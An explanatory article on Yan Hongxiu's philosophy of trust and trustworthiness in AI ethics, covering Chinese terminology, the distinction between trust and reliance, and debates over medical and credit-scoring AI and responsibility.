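# Yan Hongxiu on trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics

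## Who is Yan Hongxiu, and what do trust and trustworthiness mean?

Yan Hongxiu (闫宏秀) is a Chinese philosopher and a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. She works on the philosophy of technology and on data ethics, the study of what people owe one another when they collect, share and use data. Since 2019 she has written in Chinese about trust and trustworthiness as a way to understand the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI).

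The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" in April 2019, and "trustworthy AI" is now a stock phrase among governments and companies. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Serve as Trustee*, He Li (何丽, 2023) writes that there is a worldwide consensus on building trustworthy AI, but that scholars still dispute the concept. Some of the dispute is about what machines are, but a good deal of it is about words, because trusting differs from relying, deserving trust differs from being trusted, and Chinese and English mark these distinctions differently.

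### Yan's post, public roles and papers

Yan teaches and supervises doctoral students at her university's School of Marxism. Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰) and colleagues (2026) list her public roles in a short biography in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Risk Shifts and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence"), a Fudan University report of July 2026. She is chief expert of a major Ministry of Education research project on the digital future and the philosophical foundations of data ethics. She is also deputy director of the science and technology ethics committee of the Chinese national association for ethics (中国伦理学会), a vice-chair of the Shanghai society for the "dialectics of nature" (the traditional Chinese Marxist name for the philosophy of science and technology), and a committee member of the Shanghai Institute of Digital Governance.

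Yan advised on the Fudan report as an expert but was not in its twelve-member writing group, so its main proposal, an ethics in which humans and intelligent machines enter into a contract, is not evidence of her own views. She did co-write an earlier report in the same series, "ASI: Minority Report" (May 2025), with Yang and a third author. According to a summary by Yang and colleagues, it argued that no single discipline can deal with the risks of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI well beyond human ability, and called for a global regulatory framework and shared values. In June 2025 Fudan University also reported a talk by Yan on "superalignment", the problem of keeping such systems in line with human aims. She asked how far alignment should go as well as how to achieve it, and identified four ways it can fail, including defects in model training.

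Yan has written about trust since at least 2019, when the journal 理论探索 published her "可信任:人工智能伦理未来图景的一种有效描绘" (roughly, "Trustworthiness: an effective depiction of the future of AI ethics"; no. 4, pp. 38–42). In 2023 she published "负责任人工智能的信任模塑:从理念到实践" ("Shaping trust for responsible AI: from idea to practice") in 云南社会科学 (no. 4, pp. 40–49). Song and Yan (2024), "算法信任的本质问题探析:从概念到构成" ("On the Essential Issue of Algorithmic Trust"), appeared in Northeastern University's social science journal (no. 6, pp. 28–35). Song Shengnan (宋胜男), a doctoral student at Shanghai Jiao Tong, is its first and corresponding author, so some of the phrasing may not be Yan's own.

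Few of Yan's papers are openly available in full. For the 2024 paper, the Northeastern journal posts the abstract, in Chinese and English, and the reference list. In the abstract, Song and Yan describe algorithmic trust (算法信任) as a product of fusing technological trust (trust in technical systems) with interpersonal trust (trust between people). The 2019 paper appears in the reference list, but a title is thin evidence. It shows that Yan proposed trustworthiness as a picture of where AI ethics is heading, but doesn't explain her reasons.

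### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform as predicted. A traveller who plans the morning around a station clock relies on the clock and expects only the right time from it. Trust includes this kind of expectation, but the one who trusts (the trustor) also expects something more from the person or thing they depend on (the trustee), such as goodwill or that the trustee will honour a commitment. Philosophers disagree about what this additional expectation is.

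The philosopher Annette Baier, in her 1986 article "Trust and Antitrust", distinguishes trust from reliance by goodwill. Wang and Liu (2026) explain her distinction in *How is "Trust" Between Humans and Machines Possible* with the example of an accurate clock. They write that people can rely on many things, including the clock, but say they trust only when they believe the other party has some goodwill toward them.

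Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by how we react when they fail. We are disappointed when something we relied on fails, but we can feel betrayed when someone we trusted lets us down. If the station clock stops and a traveller misses a train, the traveller is annoyed. If the traveller misses it because a friend who had promised to wake them decided not to bother, the traveller also has a complaint against the friend. It makes sense to feel betrayed only by someone who owed us something, or who we thought cared.

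The test is limited because it shows what the trustor expected, and people can expect the wrong things. Many drivers, for example, have felt betrayed by a car. A feeling of betrayal is therefore good evidence that someone had adopted an attitude of trust, but much weaker evidence that the attitude suited its object. Whether trust suits AI is itself disputed. Chen (2021), a philosopher who treats trust as a relation between trustor and trustee that exists only when certain conditions hold, counts a "reliance-without-trust" sceptic among the opponents of any theory of trust in AI.

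Russell Hardin, an American political scientist, gave a different account of what trust adds to reliance. On his view, we trust people whose interests include our own. For example, a shopkeeper may give honest weight because she wants her customers back next week. She need not feel any warmth towards them, as long as their getting a fair deal is part of what she wants for herself and they have grounds to think so. Hardin would say the customers trust her, but by Baier's standard they look more like people relying on a predictable motive. A writer who speaks of "trust" without choosing between these accounts leaves the reader unsure how much she is claiming. Song and Yan cite Hardin's book *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) first in their reference list, which shows that they know his account but not that they adopt it. Their abstract defines trust neither by interests nor by goodwill.

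A finer scale comes from Maj Tuomela and Solveig Hofmann, who set out in 2003 to give trust a structure precise enough for a computer program to simulate. As Wang and Liu present it, the scale has three grades:

- *Rational social normative trust.* The trustor has three reasons: the trustee is able to do the thing, a social norm in their present cooperation tells the trustee to do it, and the trustee willingly accepts that norm. From these reasons the trustor forms the belief that the trustee will do it, and trusts on the strength of that belief.
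- *Predictive trust.* The trustor judges only how likely the trustee is to act, without counting on any moral or normative commitment.
- *Predictive reliance.* No trust is involved. The person goes ahead because the expected benefit outweighs the risk.

An observer who counts only how often people hand things over, or how often they use a system, learns little about whether they trust, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. Someone who lends a car and needs it back by six may think the borrower can return it on time, ought to, and accepts that he ought to. The lender may instead have noticed only that the borrower is usually punctual. Or the lender may have no view of the borrower's character and lend the car because the fee covers the cost of a taxi.

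The top grade is closer to Baier's view than the other two are, because the trustee's motive matters. But the motive it requires is acceptance of a norm, not goodwill, so a conscientious official who dislikes you could meet all three conditions. Anyone inclined to think you can trust such an official has a reason to look for the "more" in commitments and duties rather than in feeling.

### Reliability and trustworthiness

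Reliance and trust are attitudes of the person who depends on someone or something, while reliability and trustworthiness are qualities of the person or thing depended on. Reliability means consistent performance of a function under stated conditions, and an engineer can estimate it from failure rates. A brake that works every time on dry roads is reliable under those conditions, but may not be reliable on wet ones. Trustworthiness means deserving trust, so what it requires depends on the theory of trust. Baier's theory requires goodwill towards the trustor, while Hardin's requires that the trusted party's interests include the trustor's.

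A thing can therefore be highly reliable and still fall short. A navigation app may always find the best route while quietly selling data on its users' movements to advertisers. Its users would have no grounds to complain about the routes, but they may well have a complaint against the company, which most people would see as the one that broke a commitment.

In practice, the attitude of trust can also fall short of a system's trustworthiness or exceed it. Hu, Chen and Liu (2024), in *The Trust Construction of Large Language Models*, observe that the industry has done a great deal of technical work on trustworthy AI, but public trust in AI has not risen noticeably. They conclude that solving this problem requires examining how language models work and clarifying how trust relates to trustworthiness. Wang and Liu worry about the opposite case. A user who has repeatedly seen a system succeed,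 without seeing how it works or where its limits lie, can come to think it is more reliable than it is. They call this a false sense of security. More trust would help in the situation Hu and colleagues describe only if the systems deserve it, and it would make things worse in the one that worries Wang and Liu. "Increasing trust in AI" is therefore a poor goal until someone has said how trustworthy the systems are.

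### The Chinese words

Yan writes in a language with several words in this area, and translators tend to bring most of them into English as "trustworthy".

| Word | Make-up | Usual English | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 信任 (xinren) | 信 "believe", 任 "entrust" | trust | the attitude or the relation; noun and verb |
| 依赖 (yilai) | both parts carry the sense of depending | reliance, dependence | Wang and Liu's word for reliance |
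| 可信任 (kexinren) | 可 "-able" or "worth", plus 信任 | trustworthy, trustworthiness | the title of Yan's 2019 paper |
| 可信 (kexin) | 可 plus 信 | trustworthy, credible, trusted | policy and engineering |
| 可信赖 (kexinlai) | 可 plus 信 and 赖 "rely" | trustworthy | general and policy prose |
| 可靠 (kekao) | 可 plus 靠 "lean on" | reliable | performance of people and things |

Some of the trouble comes from the prefix 可, which can mean that something is possible, as "-able" does in "washable", or that something merits a response, as in "admirable". So 可信任 can suggest either that people are able to trust a thing or that the thing deserves trust. English "trustworthy" has only the second sense. Adding 性, "-ness", makes 可信任 unambiguously a noun for the quality, and He Li uses 可信任性 when proposing to look at the AI's own qualities instead of starting from the person who trusts. Yan's 2019 title uses 可信任 without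 性. "Trustworthiness" is the natural translation, but it has to be a noun for a quality, which her Chinese leaves a little open.

The shorter 可信 has strong engineering associations. It appears in 可信人工智能, "trustworthy AI", and in 可信计算, "trusted computing", a family of techniques for checking that a computer runs only approved software. Chinese uses the same word for "trusted" and "trustworthy" here, so the word doesn't mark the difference between a component that is trusted and one that deserves to be. Song and Yan's paper draws on both the technical and the social vocabulary. Its references include a survey of trusted computing and a well-known taxonomy of dependable and secure computing, as well as Hume, Dewey and the sociologist Niklas Luhmann.

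Some authors distinguish between the longer word, 可信任, and the shorter one, 可信. In *Reconstructing Legislative Purposes and Normative Evolution of Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, the legal scholar Wang Yi makes 可信任 the central purpose of a future AI law and applies 可信 to what the law would regulate, namely algorithms, data, the parties involved and governance. The English version of the title translates 可信任 as "Trust Worthiness", so translating 可信 as "trustworthy" would hide the distinction. However, this is one author's usage and not a fixed rule of Chinese.

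Translation into Chinese also loses distinctions. In an appendix on AI principles around the world, Yang and colleagues translate "trustworthy" in three ways: 可信任 in the 2019 EU guidelines, 可信赖 in the EU's later AI Act, and 值得信赖 ("worth trusting and relying on") in a 2023 United States executive order. They also use 可靠 both for "reliable" in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework and for "secure" in the executive order, although a system can work reliably and still have no defence against an attacker. The character 赖 occurs in both 信赖 (trust) and 依赖 (reliance), so 可信赖 includes the idea of reliance, which Baier wants to keep separate from trust.

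The word for "trustee" varies too. He Li uses 置信对象, roughly "the object in which one places belief". Statisticians use the same 置信 in their term for a confidence interval, and for an English reader the choice makes the trustee sound more like a source of dependable output than a person with obligations.

信 by itself, however, is an old moral word for the Confucian virtue of keeping faith with what one has said. *Confucian 'Trustworthy AI'* argues that the Confucian view of trust offers another way to think about the ethics and governance of AI. The abstract of Yan's 2024 paper does not appeal to this view, and none of the paper's 23 references is a Confucian text, so the fact that she writes in Chinese is not enough reason to attribute the view to her.

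Even 算法信任, literally "algorithmic trust", has no settled meaning. In *算法信任的法律性质* ("The Legal Nature of Algorithmic Trust"), Huang Weiwen (黄伟文) finds that legal scholars use it to mean a feeling of trust in algorithms (信任感), the trustworthiness of algorithms (可信性), or trust in the institutions that govern them. Huang rejects all of these for legal purposes and defines it as a special relation of entrustment, which arises when an algorithm's provider and users deal with one another. Song and Yan's fusion of technological and interpersonal trust is another possible meaning. It is easy to miss in English, because "algorithmic trust" sounds as if it means only trust in an algorithm.

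## How is trust supposed to explain the ethics of AI?

Yan begins with how people and AI come to be connected, and she treats trust as the basis of that connection. In *技术如何“信任”人* ("How Does Technology 'Trust' People?", 2022), a paper on how banks score borrowers, the philosophers Li Yanhua (李雁华) and Du Haitao (杜海涛) quote three sentences of Yan's 2019 paper from a three-page version that the digest journal 社会科学文摘 printed later that year.

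### From trust to trustworthiness

In the three sentences, Yan makes these claims:

1. With AI, people and technology enter a new kind of deep fusion, which forms on the basis of "a certain trust" (某种信任).
2. This trust is a precondition of the relation between people and AI.
3. It includes trust between people in the traditional sense, but also people's trust in AI and trust between AI systems.

The paper's title states the conclusion, that trustworthiness is an effective depiction (有效描绘) of the future of AI ethics. The three claims don't establish this on their own, because they are about trust, which people can give to a swindler, while trustworthiness means deserving trust. The argument also needs the premise that AI ethics should examine whether people's trust is deserved. That premise is reasonable, and Yan may well argue for it elsewhere, but she doesn't in the quoted sentences. She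 also doesn't criticise earlier AI ethics there, so they don't explain why she looked for a new approach.

The title also leaves open whether she is forecasting where AI ethics will go or recommending where it should go, since 描绘 ("depict") could mean either. As a forecast, the title has held up well, given how many governments and companies now speak of "trustworthy AI", though the phrase's popularity doesn't show that it explains anything. As a recommendation, the title needs an argument that people reason better about AI when they start from trust than when they start from other concepts, such as harm or rights.

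The second claim is open to doubt. A woman who applies for a loan has a relation with the bank's scoring system whether or not she trusts it or even knows it exists. The bank's managers trust the system, or at least rely on it, and their confidence is enough to subject her to it. Yan's "certain trust" is broad enough to include the managers' trust, but then the precondition is only that the stronger party trusts the system, which gives the weaker party no reassurance. Li and Du argue that if trust between people and machines is to have moral meaning, it must rest on the public's trust in the machine, not the company's.

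Trust between AI systems raises a similar difficulty. Security engineers often build networks on a "zero trust" design, in which the network checks every request, including those from its own machines. These checks allow the machines to work together. In their 2024 paper, Song and Yan cite John Kindervag's 2010 report on this design and *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005), in which Karen Cook, Russell Hardin and Margaret Levi argue that people in modern societies often cooperate without trusting one another. Both works count against treating trust as a precondition, though the citations alone don't show how Song and Yan respond to them.

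Yan's third claim is useful even if the second is too strong, because it helps a reader break a problem into parts. Suppose a hospital uses a program to help diagnose cancer. The patient trusts the doctor, the doctor trusts the program, and the program uses scans that another program has cleaned up. A wrong diagnosis could start at any of these points, and each would need a different remedy. Asking whether "the AI" is ethical would not distinguish between them.

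Li and Du quote Yan as an authority, straight after mentioning the EU guidelines, to establish that trust between people and machines matters. They neither defend nor dispute her claims. Then they turn to a relation she doesn't list, the "trust" an algorithm places in a person. They describe it as a reflection of interpersonal trust, so it might fit under the first kind of trust Yan names. It is still easy to overlook, because research on trustworthy AI is usually about whether people can trust the algorithm.

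### Opacity, data, bias and responsibility

In the quoted sentences and the abstract of the 2024 paper, Yan doesn't discuss particular problems such as opacity or bias. Other Chinese authors have discussed these problems in terms of trust, and their work is the best available test of whether her starting point helps.

The appeal to trust succeeds most clearly in explaining why opacity matters. Medical AI can predict some diseases more accurately than doctors, but nobody can fully explain how it reaches a given prediction. Some people argue that we should trust it anyway, since we trust doctors, who often diagnose from intuition and experience that they can't explain either. Xu Hanhui (徐汉辉, 2020), in *基于“医患信任”理论的医疗 AI 可信度问题的探讨* ("On the Trustworthiness of Medical AI, Based on the Theory of Doctor–Patient Trust"), replies that the comparison fails because trust in doctors and trust in AI have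 completely different foundations.

The intuitive doctor and the machine are both opaque, so opacity alone can't distinguish them. Xu's reply works only because it is about what the patient's trust is based on. One plausible difference is that a doctor who can't explain her hunch has still taken on a duty to the patient, and can lose her licence for neglecting it. A hospital could try to provide something similar for the machine by making a named doctor answer for its predictions, which would help even if the program stayed just as opaque.

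Dong Qingling (董青岭, 2024) finds a different harm from opacity in *人工智能时代的算法黑箱与信任重建* ("Algorithmic Black Box and Trust Reconstruction in the Era of Artificial Intelligence"). Dong argues that online anonymity and the influence of algorithms are also reducing trust between people, and wants AI governance to rebuild it alongside trust in machines. An engineer who treats opacity as a property of one system could miss this harm, since it affects relations between people who may never have used the system. But anonymity is not a form of algorithmic opacity, and people distrusted strangers online long before AI. "Loss of trust" can have several causes, and a regulator would still have to separate them.

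The lending systems that Li and Du study raise issues of both data use and bias. Banks used to score borrowers mainly on past defaults and on their ability and willingness to repay. Newer systems also use social behaviour, personal preferences, identity details and the security of the borrower's devices. In Li and Du's example, a bank might count a doctoral student's failure to graduate on time as a sign of credit risk.

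Someone could object to this on the grounds that the bank uses irrelevant data or treats some groups worse than others. Li and Du ask instead how the algorithm "trusts" the borrower. The word, which they keep in quotation marks, is a figure of speech for a risk calculation, but it draws attention to the fact that suspicion comes first. The bank's system treats every applicant as a possible defaulter until the data rule that out. This complaint is different from the one about bias, because a bank could remove all bias against a region or an ethnic group and still treat all of its customers this way.

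Li and Du want the systems to keep doubting people, but not on the basis of identity, background, region or race. They hold that a risk-control system is trustworthy to the extent that its doubts are reasonable. Trust helps them notice the problem, but they rely on justice to decide which doubts are reasonable. An engineer can judge how risky a bridge is from the amount of cement and the thickness of the steel, but it takes further argument to establish which facts about someone's life support the judgement that they are likely to default, and whether they deserve that judgement. Li and Du conclude that trust should rest on the justice of the algorithm and not on its technical benefits.

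Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when a system that learns for itself does serious damage and no person can properly be blamed. Wang and Liu trace part of the gap to the way people depend on these systems. When people hand an important task to a very reliable tool and only watch over it, they feel less responsible and pay less attention. Designers, data scientists, companies, users and regulators may each contribute a little to the harm, but none of them enough to settle who is to blame. People usually ask who is responsible after an accident, but they can ask about trust earlier, while the system still seems to be working well and people are starting to check it less.

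Li and Du consider a different response, in which people and intelligent systems act as a "composite agent" and share responsibility. They admit that banks are unlikely to adopt it, because banks lend for profit and have little interest in building moral judgement into their scoring, but they still hope for a version of it. The danger is that a bank could use this arrangement to blame software, which can't pay compensation or change its behaviour out of remorse.

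### Algorithmic trust in the 2024 paper

Song and Yan extend the argument from the relation between people and AI to society as a whole. They call trust the cornerstone (基石) of human civilisation. As society becomes digital, they write, algorithmic trust meets its needs and becomes a key issue for AI ethics. Algorithms make life more convenient, but flaws in their application have set off a crisis of trust that affects the orderly running of public and private life. Song and Yan conclude that researchers should start from how the technology has evolved, then work out what algorithmic trust is and how it is structured. They expect the results to help rebuild the ethical order of a digital society and strengthen legal regulation.

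Even if the opening claim is right and civilisation depends on trust, it may not depend on trust in algorithms. A person can trust her neighbours, her doctor and the courts while ignoring everything a recommendation algorithm shows her.

Song and Yan's better argument is that algorithmic trust fuses technological trust with interpersonal trust. If so, a failure of the technology can also damage trust between people. For example, if judges set bail with a scoring tool that turns out to be badly wrong, defendants may lose confidence in the judges as well as the tool.

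If algorithmic trust truly fuses technological and interpersonal trust, however, it becomes harder to tell which one failed. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine. The user may have expected too much of the software, or the company may have broken a promise to test it, and the two failures call for different remedies. Hu and colleagues, writing about large language models, describe the two kinds of trust as interacting, which leaves them distinct, so an investigator can still separate the two failures. They add that trust in these models is reasonable only under effective supervision. Song and Yan don't specify in their abstract how complete they think the fusion is.

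Song and Yan also don't list its components in their abstract, although the paper is subtitled "From Concept to Composition". Their keywords include "trust regulation" (信任调节) and "trust structure" (信任结构), but these are topics, not components. In Huang's legal account, algorithmic trust has three constitutive elements: the algorithm's capability (算法能力), its intention (算法意图) and cognition of the algorithm (算法认知). He holds that the law protects algorithmic trust by making sure all three are effectively realised. His elements can't simply fill the gap in Song and Yan's abstract, because he is analysing a relation between an algorithm's provider and its users, while they are analysing a fusion of two kinds of trust.

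Song and Yan are more definite about the cause of the crisis. They blame flaws in how people apply algorithms, not public ignorance or fear. If they are right, the solution is to fix those flaws rather than run a publicity campaign, because people who stop trusting a defective system are responding sensibly.

### Does trust order the other values or rename them?

A sceptic could grant all of this and still think that trust adds nothing of its own. If "trustworthy" just means safe, fair, transparent and accountable, then calling a system trustworthy only repeats that list in one word, and the disputes about each item remain. *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics* (Reinhardt 2022) also notes the apparent consensus on trustworthy AI. That consensus is easy to reach, because a company and its critics can both endorse the word and mean different things by it.

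Wang Yi answers this question most directly, though he is proposing legislation, not interpreting Yan. He argues that lawmakers have become stuck trying to balance efficiency, safety and innovation. Some critics say the EU's strict rules make it harder for small companies to innovate, while others say the looser American approach invites discrimination and misuse of data. Wang Yi treats trustworthiness as the hub that coordinates the three values, not as a fourth value alongside them. In his view, law already builds trust in society by fixing rights and duties, setting limits and providing remedies, so that people know what to expect.

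The difficulty comes when the values conflict. Suppose a hospital must choose between two systems for sorting emergency patients, one faster and the other less likely to miss serious cases. Asking which system patients would have better reason to trust doesn't settle the choice, because the answer depends on how much speed matters compared with missed cases, which is what the hospital wanted to know. Wang Yi also proposes grading AI systems by class and fitting the rules to the setting. Those principles could help the hospital more than the idea of a hub does, because they direct attention to the risks of a particular use.

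Trust explains more when it refers to something one party has entrusted to another. Suppose a patient gives a hospital her records so that it can treat her, and the hospital sells them to a company that trains an advertising model. The company may store the records securely, its model may be accurate and unbiased, and the hospital may have mentioned the sale in its terms and conditions. The sale could then pass most of a checklist of security, accuracy, fairness and transparency. The patient would still have a complaint, because she gave the hospital her records for treatment and it used them for something else. A longer checklist could include purpose, but the reason for adding it would be what she had entrusted to the hospital.

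Trust shows who owes what to whom, so here it is more than a new name for another value. It is less help with people outside the relationship. A surveillance system may always work as intended for the police force that bought it and still wrong the people it watches. The police could truthfully call it trustworthy. An ethics built on trust therefore has to specify to whom a system is trustworthy, and it will need some idea of rights or justice to explain why the people under surveillance count. Li and Du reach a similar point when they put the public's trust above the bank's.

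Yan does not address the renaming objection in the passages discussed here. Calling trust a precondition would give it a special place among the values, but it would not settle conflicts between them.

### Should AI ethics aim for more trust?

More trust helps only where systems deserve it. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish both trust and trustworthiness from trusting behaviour. A company can win more users without making its product more trustworthy.

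Hasselbalch, who sat on the expert group that wrote the EU guidelines, and Søe therefore want to shift the emphasis from trust to trustworthiness. They think that trust can begin to recover only after developers, companies and business models, as well as the AI, have become trustworthy. Li and Du make a related point by citing the philosopher Onora O'Neill's remark that blind trust cannot overcome a crisis of trust. They worry particularly about companies that trust their own algorithms too much, because such companies have little reason to restrain those algorithms.

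A better aim is trust that matches what a system can do, which engineers call "calibrated" trust. Designers of self-driving cars already define the conditions in which a car can operate, such as certain roads or weather. Wang and Liu discuss a proposal to build calibrated trust by having designers also state where a system morally should and should not operate. For example, a medical chatbot might be able to discuss a suicidal patient's medication, but its makers could state that it should not do so without a clinician. Users who know about such limits have grounds for trusting the system in some situations and distrusting it in others. Hu and colleagues also want to teach the public a sound view of trust, although teaching will do little for someone who can't find out a system's limits.

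Yan's 2019 title emphasises trustworthiness, which is a safer aim than trust. In the 2024 abstract, Song and Yan want to improve "the overall trust environment" (整体信任环境) and prevent technological risks. That could mean getting people to trust algorithms more or helping them tell which algorithms to trust. The works they cite don't settle which is meant, since one of them sets out design principles for increasing people's trust in chatbots. Neither the abstract nor the three sentences from 2019 covers what people should do about a system that deserves distrust.

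## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

In the 2019 sentences that Li and Du quote, Yan lists people's trust in AI alongside trust between people. Read literally, this makes the machine a trustee, something people can trust in its own right. But Yan doesn't contrast trust with reliance in those sentences, and Song and Yan don't mention reliance in their 2024 abstract, so readers have to infer from other clues how much she means by "trust" in a machine.

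### Where Yan places trust

Yan's third kind of trust, between AI systems, is the best clue to what she means by the word. Two programs that exchange data presumably have no feelings about each other and expect no goodwill. If they can still trust each other, trust in Yan's sense may require little more than acting on evidence that the other program will perform, which is close to reliance. But she may be speaking figuratively, or may credit machines with more than most philosophers do. Her phrase "a certain trust" (某种信任) suggests she is stretching the ordinary word, though it doesn't show how far.

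The 2024 abstract makes the machine less central. A fusion of technological and interpersonal trust could mean trusting both the system and the people behind it, or it could be a relation between provider and users, as it is for Huang. Song and Yan do not specify which in their abstract.

Song and Yan cite Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher who defends the idea of "e-trust". Wang and Liu describe e-trust as a stable relation between people and technical systems, based on transparent information, reliable functioning and evidence people can check. They say it requires no emotion or moral norm. But Song and Yan also cite Hardin, whose account of trust seems to exclude machines, because a machine has no interests of its own that could include the user's.

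The choice matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a diagnostic system finds nothing abnormal on a patient's chest scan, the doctor agrees, and the patient goes home. Eight months later, a second scan shows a tumour that was already visible on the first. The patient may never have heard of the system, so her trust in the doctor and the doctor's trust in the system need to be considered separately. Wang and Liao, in *Human-Machine Coupling*, likewise treat "doctor–machine" trust as a distinct part of the problem that opaque diagnostic systems raise.

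### The case against trusting machines

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that nobody can properly trust an AI system, whichever of the main theories of trust we adopt. He divides the theories into three groups:

- *Affective accounts.* The trustor counts on the trustee's goodwill or a similar feeling. AI has no emotions, so it can't meet this condition.
- *Normative accounts.* The trustor expects the trustee to do what it ought to do, and can hold it responsible if it doesn't. Nobody can hold an AI system responsible for its actions.
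- *Rational accounts.* The trustor judges from the evidence that the trustee will do what is needed. AI meets all the requirements, but Ryan argues that these accounts describe a form of reliance and not trust.

The missed tumour gives some support to Ryan's last step, which a defender of the rational accounts could say rests only on a definition. Suppose the system correctly reads 95 of every 100 scans that contain a tumour. Someone whose trust in it is only a prediction of its performance already expects five misses, and has no special complaint when one occurs. If the doctor missed the tumour because he never looked at the scan, the patient would have a complaint against him however good his average was. The rational accounts leave out this part of trust.

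On Ryan's view, the system failed and the doctor's reliance on it turned out badly. The patient can blame the doctor for relying on it carelessly, the hospital for buying it without proper tests, or the company for exaggerating its accuracy. She could reasonably feel betrayed by any of them if they had broken a commitment to her, but not by the software, because it isn't the kind of thing that can betray anyone.

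Ryan also objects to calling AI "trustworthy", as the EU guidelines do. He thinks the word encourages people to see AI as human, undermines the value of trust between people, and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use the systems. For example, a hospital that wants to avoid a lawsuit might blame its "trustworthy" system for a mistake. But the word doesn't necessarily divert responsibility, since a hospital could call its system trustworthy and still accept liability for every mistake.

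Ryan finds that machines lack emotion and cannot be held responsible. Trust can more easily do without emotion, since people can trust a conscientious official who dislikes them. It is much harder to see how they could trust someone whom nobody could ever hold to account, so defenders of trust in machines have more to explain about responsibility than about emotion.

Wang and Liu agree with much of this. They call people's supposed trust in AI "functional dependence" (功能性依赖), or "functional reliance" in their English abstract. They draw on Charles Ess, who describes AI as a disembodied other that lacks human emotion, reason and moral will. Ess thinks that trust requires a body, and that people can decide to rely on such tools but can't trust them.

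Wang and Liu also explain why the relation can still feel like trust. In experiments, Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon found that people unconsciously apply social rules to computer programs, including politeness, gender stereotypes and returning favours. Designers can strengthen the effect with friendly voices, human features and sympathetic replies. A scan-reading program may have none of these, but after a thousand correct readings the doctor can still feel falsely secure and only glance at the next scan.

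### Reliance under human control

Wang and Liu's remedy is "meaningful human control", an idea that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed in the debate over autonomous weapons. It has two conditions, neither of which requires a person to operate the system moment by moment. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people. "Tracing" requires the system's behaviour and its results to be traceable to at least one person with adequate moral and technical understanding, such as a designer, user or regulator.

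For medical AI, Wang and Liu take tracking to require output that a doctor can use in his reasoning. With each prediction, the system should show how uncertain it is, where its training data are sparse and which patients it suits. If the training data had included few patients as young as this one, seeing this would have given the doctor a reason to look again.

Tracing would help after the mistake. Wang and Liu recommend keeping records of the training data, the model version, the settings in which a hospital used it, and each input and output. An investigator could then find out whether the hospital had installed an outdated version or the doctor had ignored a warning. The records need to show what happened and who made the important decisions, but they needn't explain every internal step of the model.

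Wang and Liu add a rule from Frank Flemisch and colleagues: a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. Suppose the doctor was formally allowed to overrule the system, but the hospital gave him two minutes per scan and no information about the system's weaknesses. He had the authority to overrule it but had little ability to judge when he should. Under this rule, the hospital can't place all of the responsibility on him.

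These are good proposals, but they don't refute Ryan. Wang and Liu say that human control turns functional dependence into a normative relation between humans and machines, but all the duties they describe belong to people: designers must document their choices, hospitals must keep logs, and doctors must understand the limits of what they use. Ryan could accept all these measures and call the result careful reliance on a machine, combined with trust in the people responsible for it. A complete log might also show that nobody is to blame for the miss, because everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen it.

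### Can a machine have obligations?

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reject Ryan's conclusion that we should speak only of reliance. They think theories based on goodwill or good character are too human-centred. They argue that it makes sense to ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that the answer could be yes or no even if no car has the right kind of psychology.

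Simion and Kelp first consider Katherine Hawley's theory, which requires no particular motive. On her account, being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, both by taking care over which commitments one makes and by keeping them. A machine can't make commitments, but one might say that its design commits it to certain tasks. Simion and Kelp reply with an example much like the missed tumour, a cancer-diagnostic AI with a design flaw that leaves it unable to recognise the simplest, most common tumours. Since it works exactly as designed, it fulfils all its design-based commitments, and the theory would wrongly count it as just as trustworthy as a system that does detect such tumours.

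They therefore base a machine's obligations on its functions, which can be of two kinds. Its *design function* is what its designers intended it to do. Its *etiological function* is what things of its type did in the past that benefited people and that helps explain why the type still exists. For example, the etiological function of knives is to cut, because that is why people kept making them. If the two functions impose different requirements, the etiological one takes priority. Cancer-diagnostic systems continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so the flawed system ought to recognise common ones regardless of its design plan.

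On this account, an AI system is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its function-based obligations to do that task. The closer a system comes to this, the more trustworthy it is, and the context determines how close is close enough. One missed tumour is therefore weak evidence against a system, especially if the tumour was rare or faint. But a system that regularly misses obvious tumours is untrustworthy, even if the company built it exactly as planned.

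This answers the objection that a machine can't be trustworthy because it lacks feelings, but it does less to answer the objection about responsibility. A washing machine that floods the kitchen has failed to do what it is for, but it hasn't wronged anyone. Similarly, Simion and Kelp can explain why the diagnostic system is defective, but their account doesn't give the patient anyone to blame. They mention Baier's idea that trust can be betrayed, but they don't explain how an AI system could betray someone. An accurate clock also seems to meet their standard, although under Baier's distinction we only rely on a clock.

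A product may also survive because it benefits someone other than the people it affects. Suppose hospitals keep buying a system mainly because it shortens radiologists' working hours. Saving time might then be the function that explains why the system exists, and it could perform that function very well while missing tumours. Simion and Kelp would need to explain why the patient's benefit counts for more than the hospital's.

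Fang Hongqing, a philosopher at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, offers an account that includes the patient's interests. In *如何让人工智能可信？* ("How Can AI Be Made Trustworthy?"), an October 2026 article in the newspaper Guangming Daily, Fang requires an AI system's competence to match its commitments. Fang doesn't think machines form moral intentions. Their "commitments" are expectations that come from their design, development, deployment and social role. A medical system's commitments include improving diagnosis and protecting patients' rights and interests, so a system that only saves the hospital time would fall short.

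Because Fang's account counts social role as well as design, it can also deal with Simion and Kelp's flawed system. People expect a cancer-diagnostic system to find common tumours, even if its designers forgot to include them. The account also covers a failure unrelated to the software's accuracy. A system may read images well but not be competent to make a full clinical diagnosis. If a hospital uses it as a substitute for that diagnosis, the hospital gives it a commitment beyond its competence.

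Fang says that a doctor who hands image reading over to AI is still responsible for the diagnosis. But the last person to use the system shouldn't automatically take all the blame, because developers train and test it, companies decide how to deploy it, professionals decide how to use it and regulators assess its risks. Fang wants responsibility to follow this real division of abilities. For the missed tumour, that could make the doctor responsible for failing to check and the company for claiming that no check was necessary.

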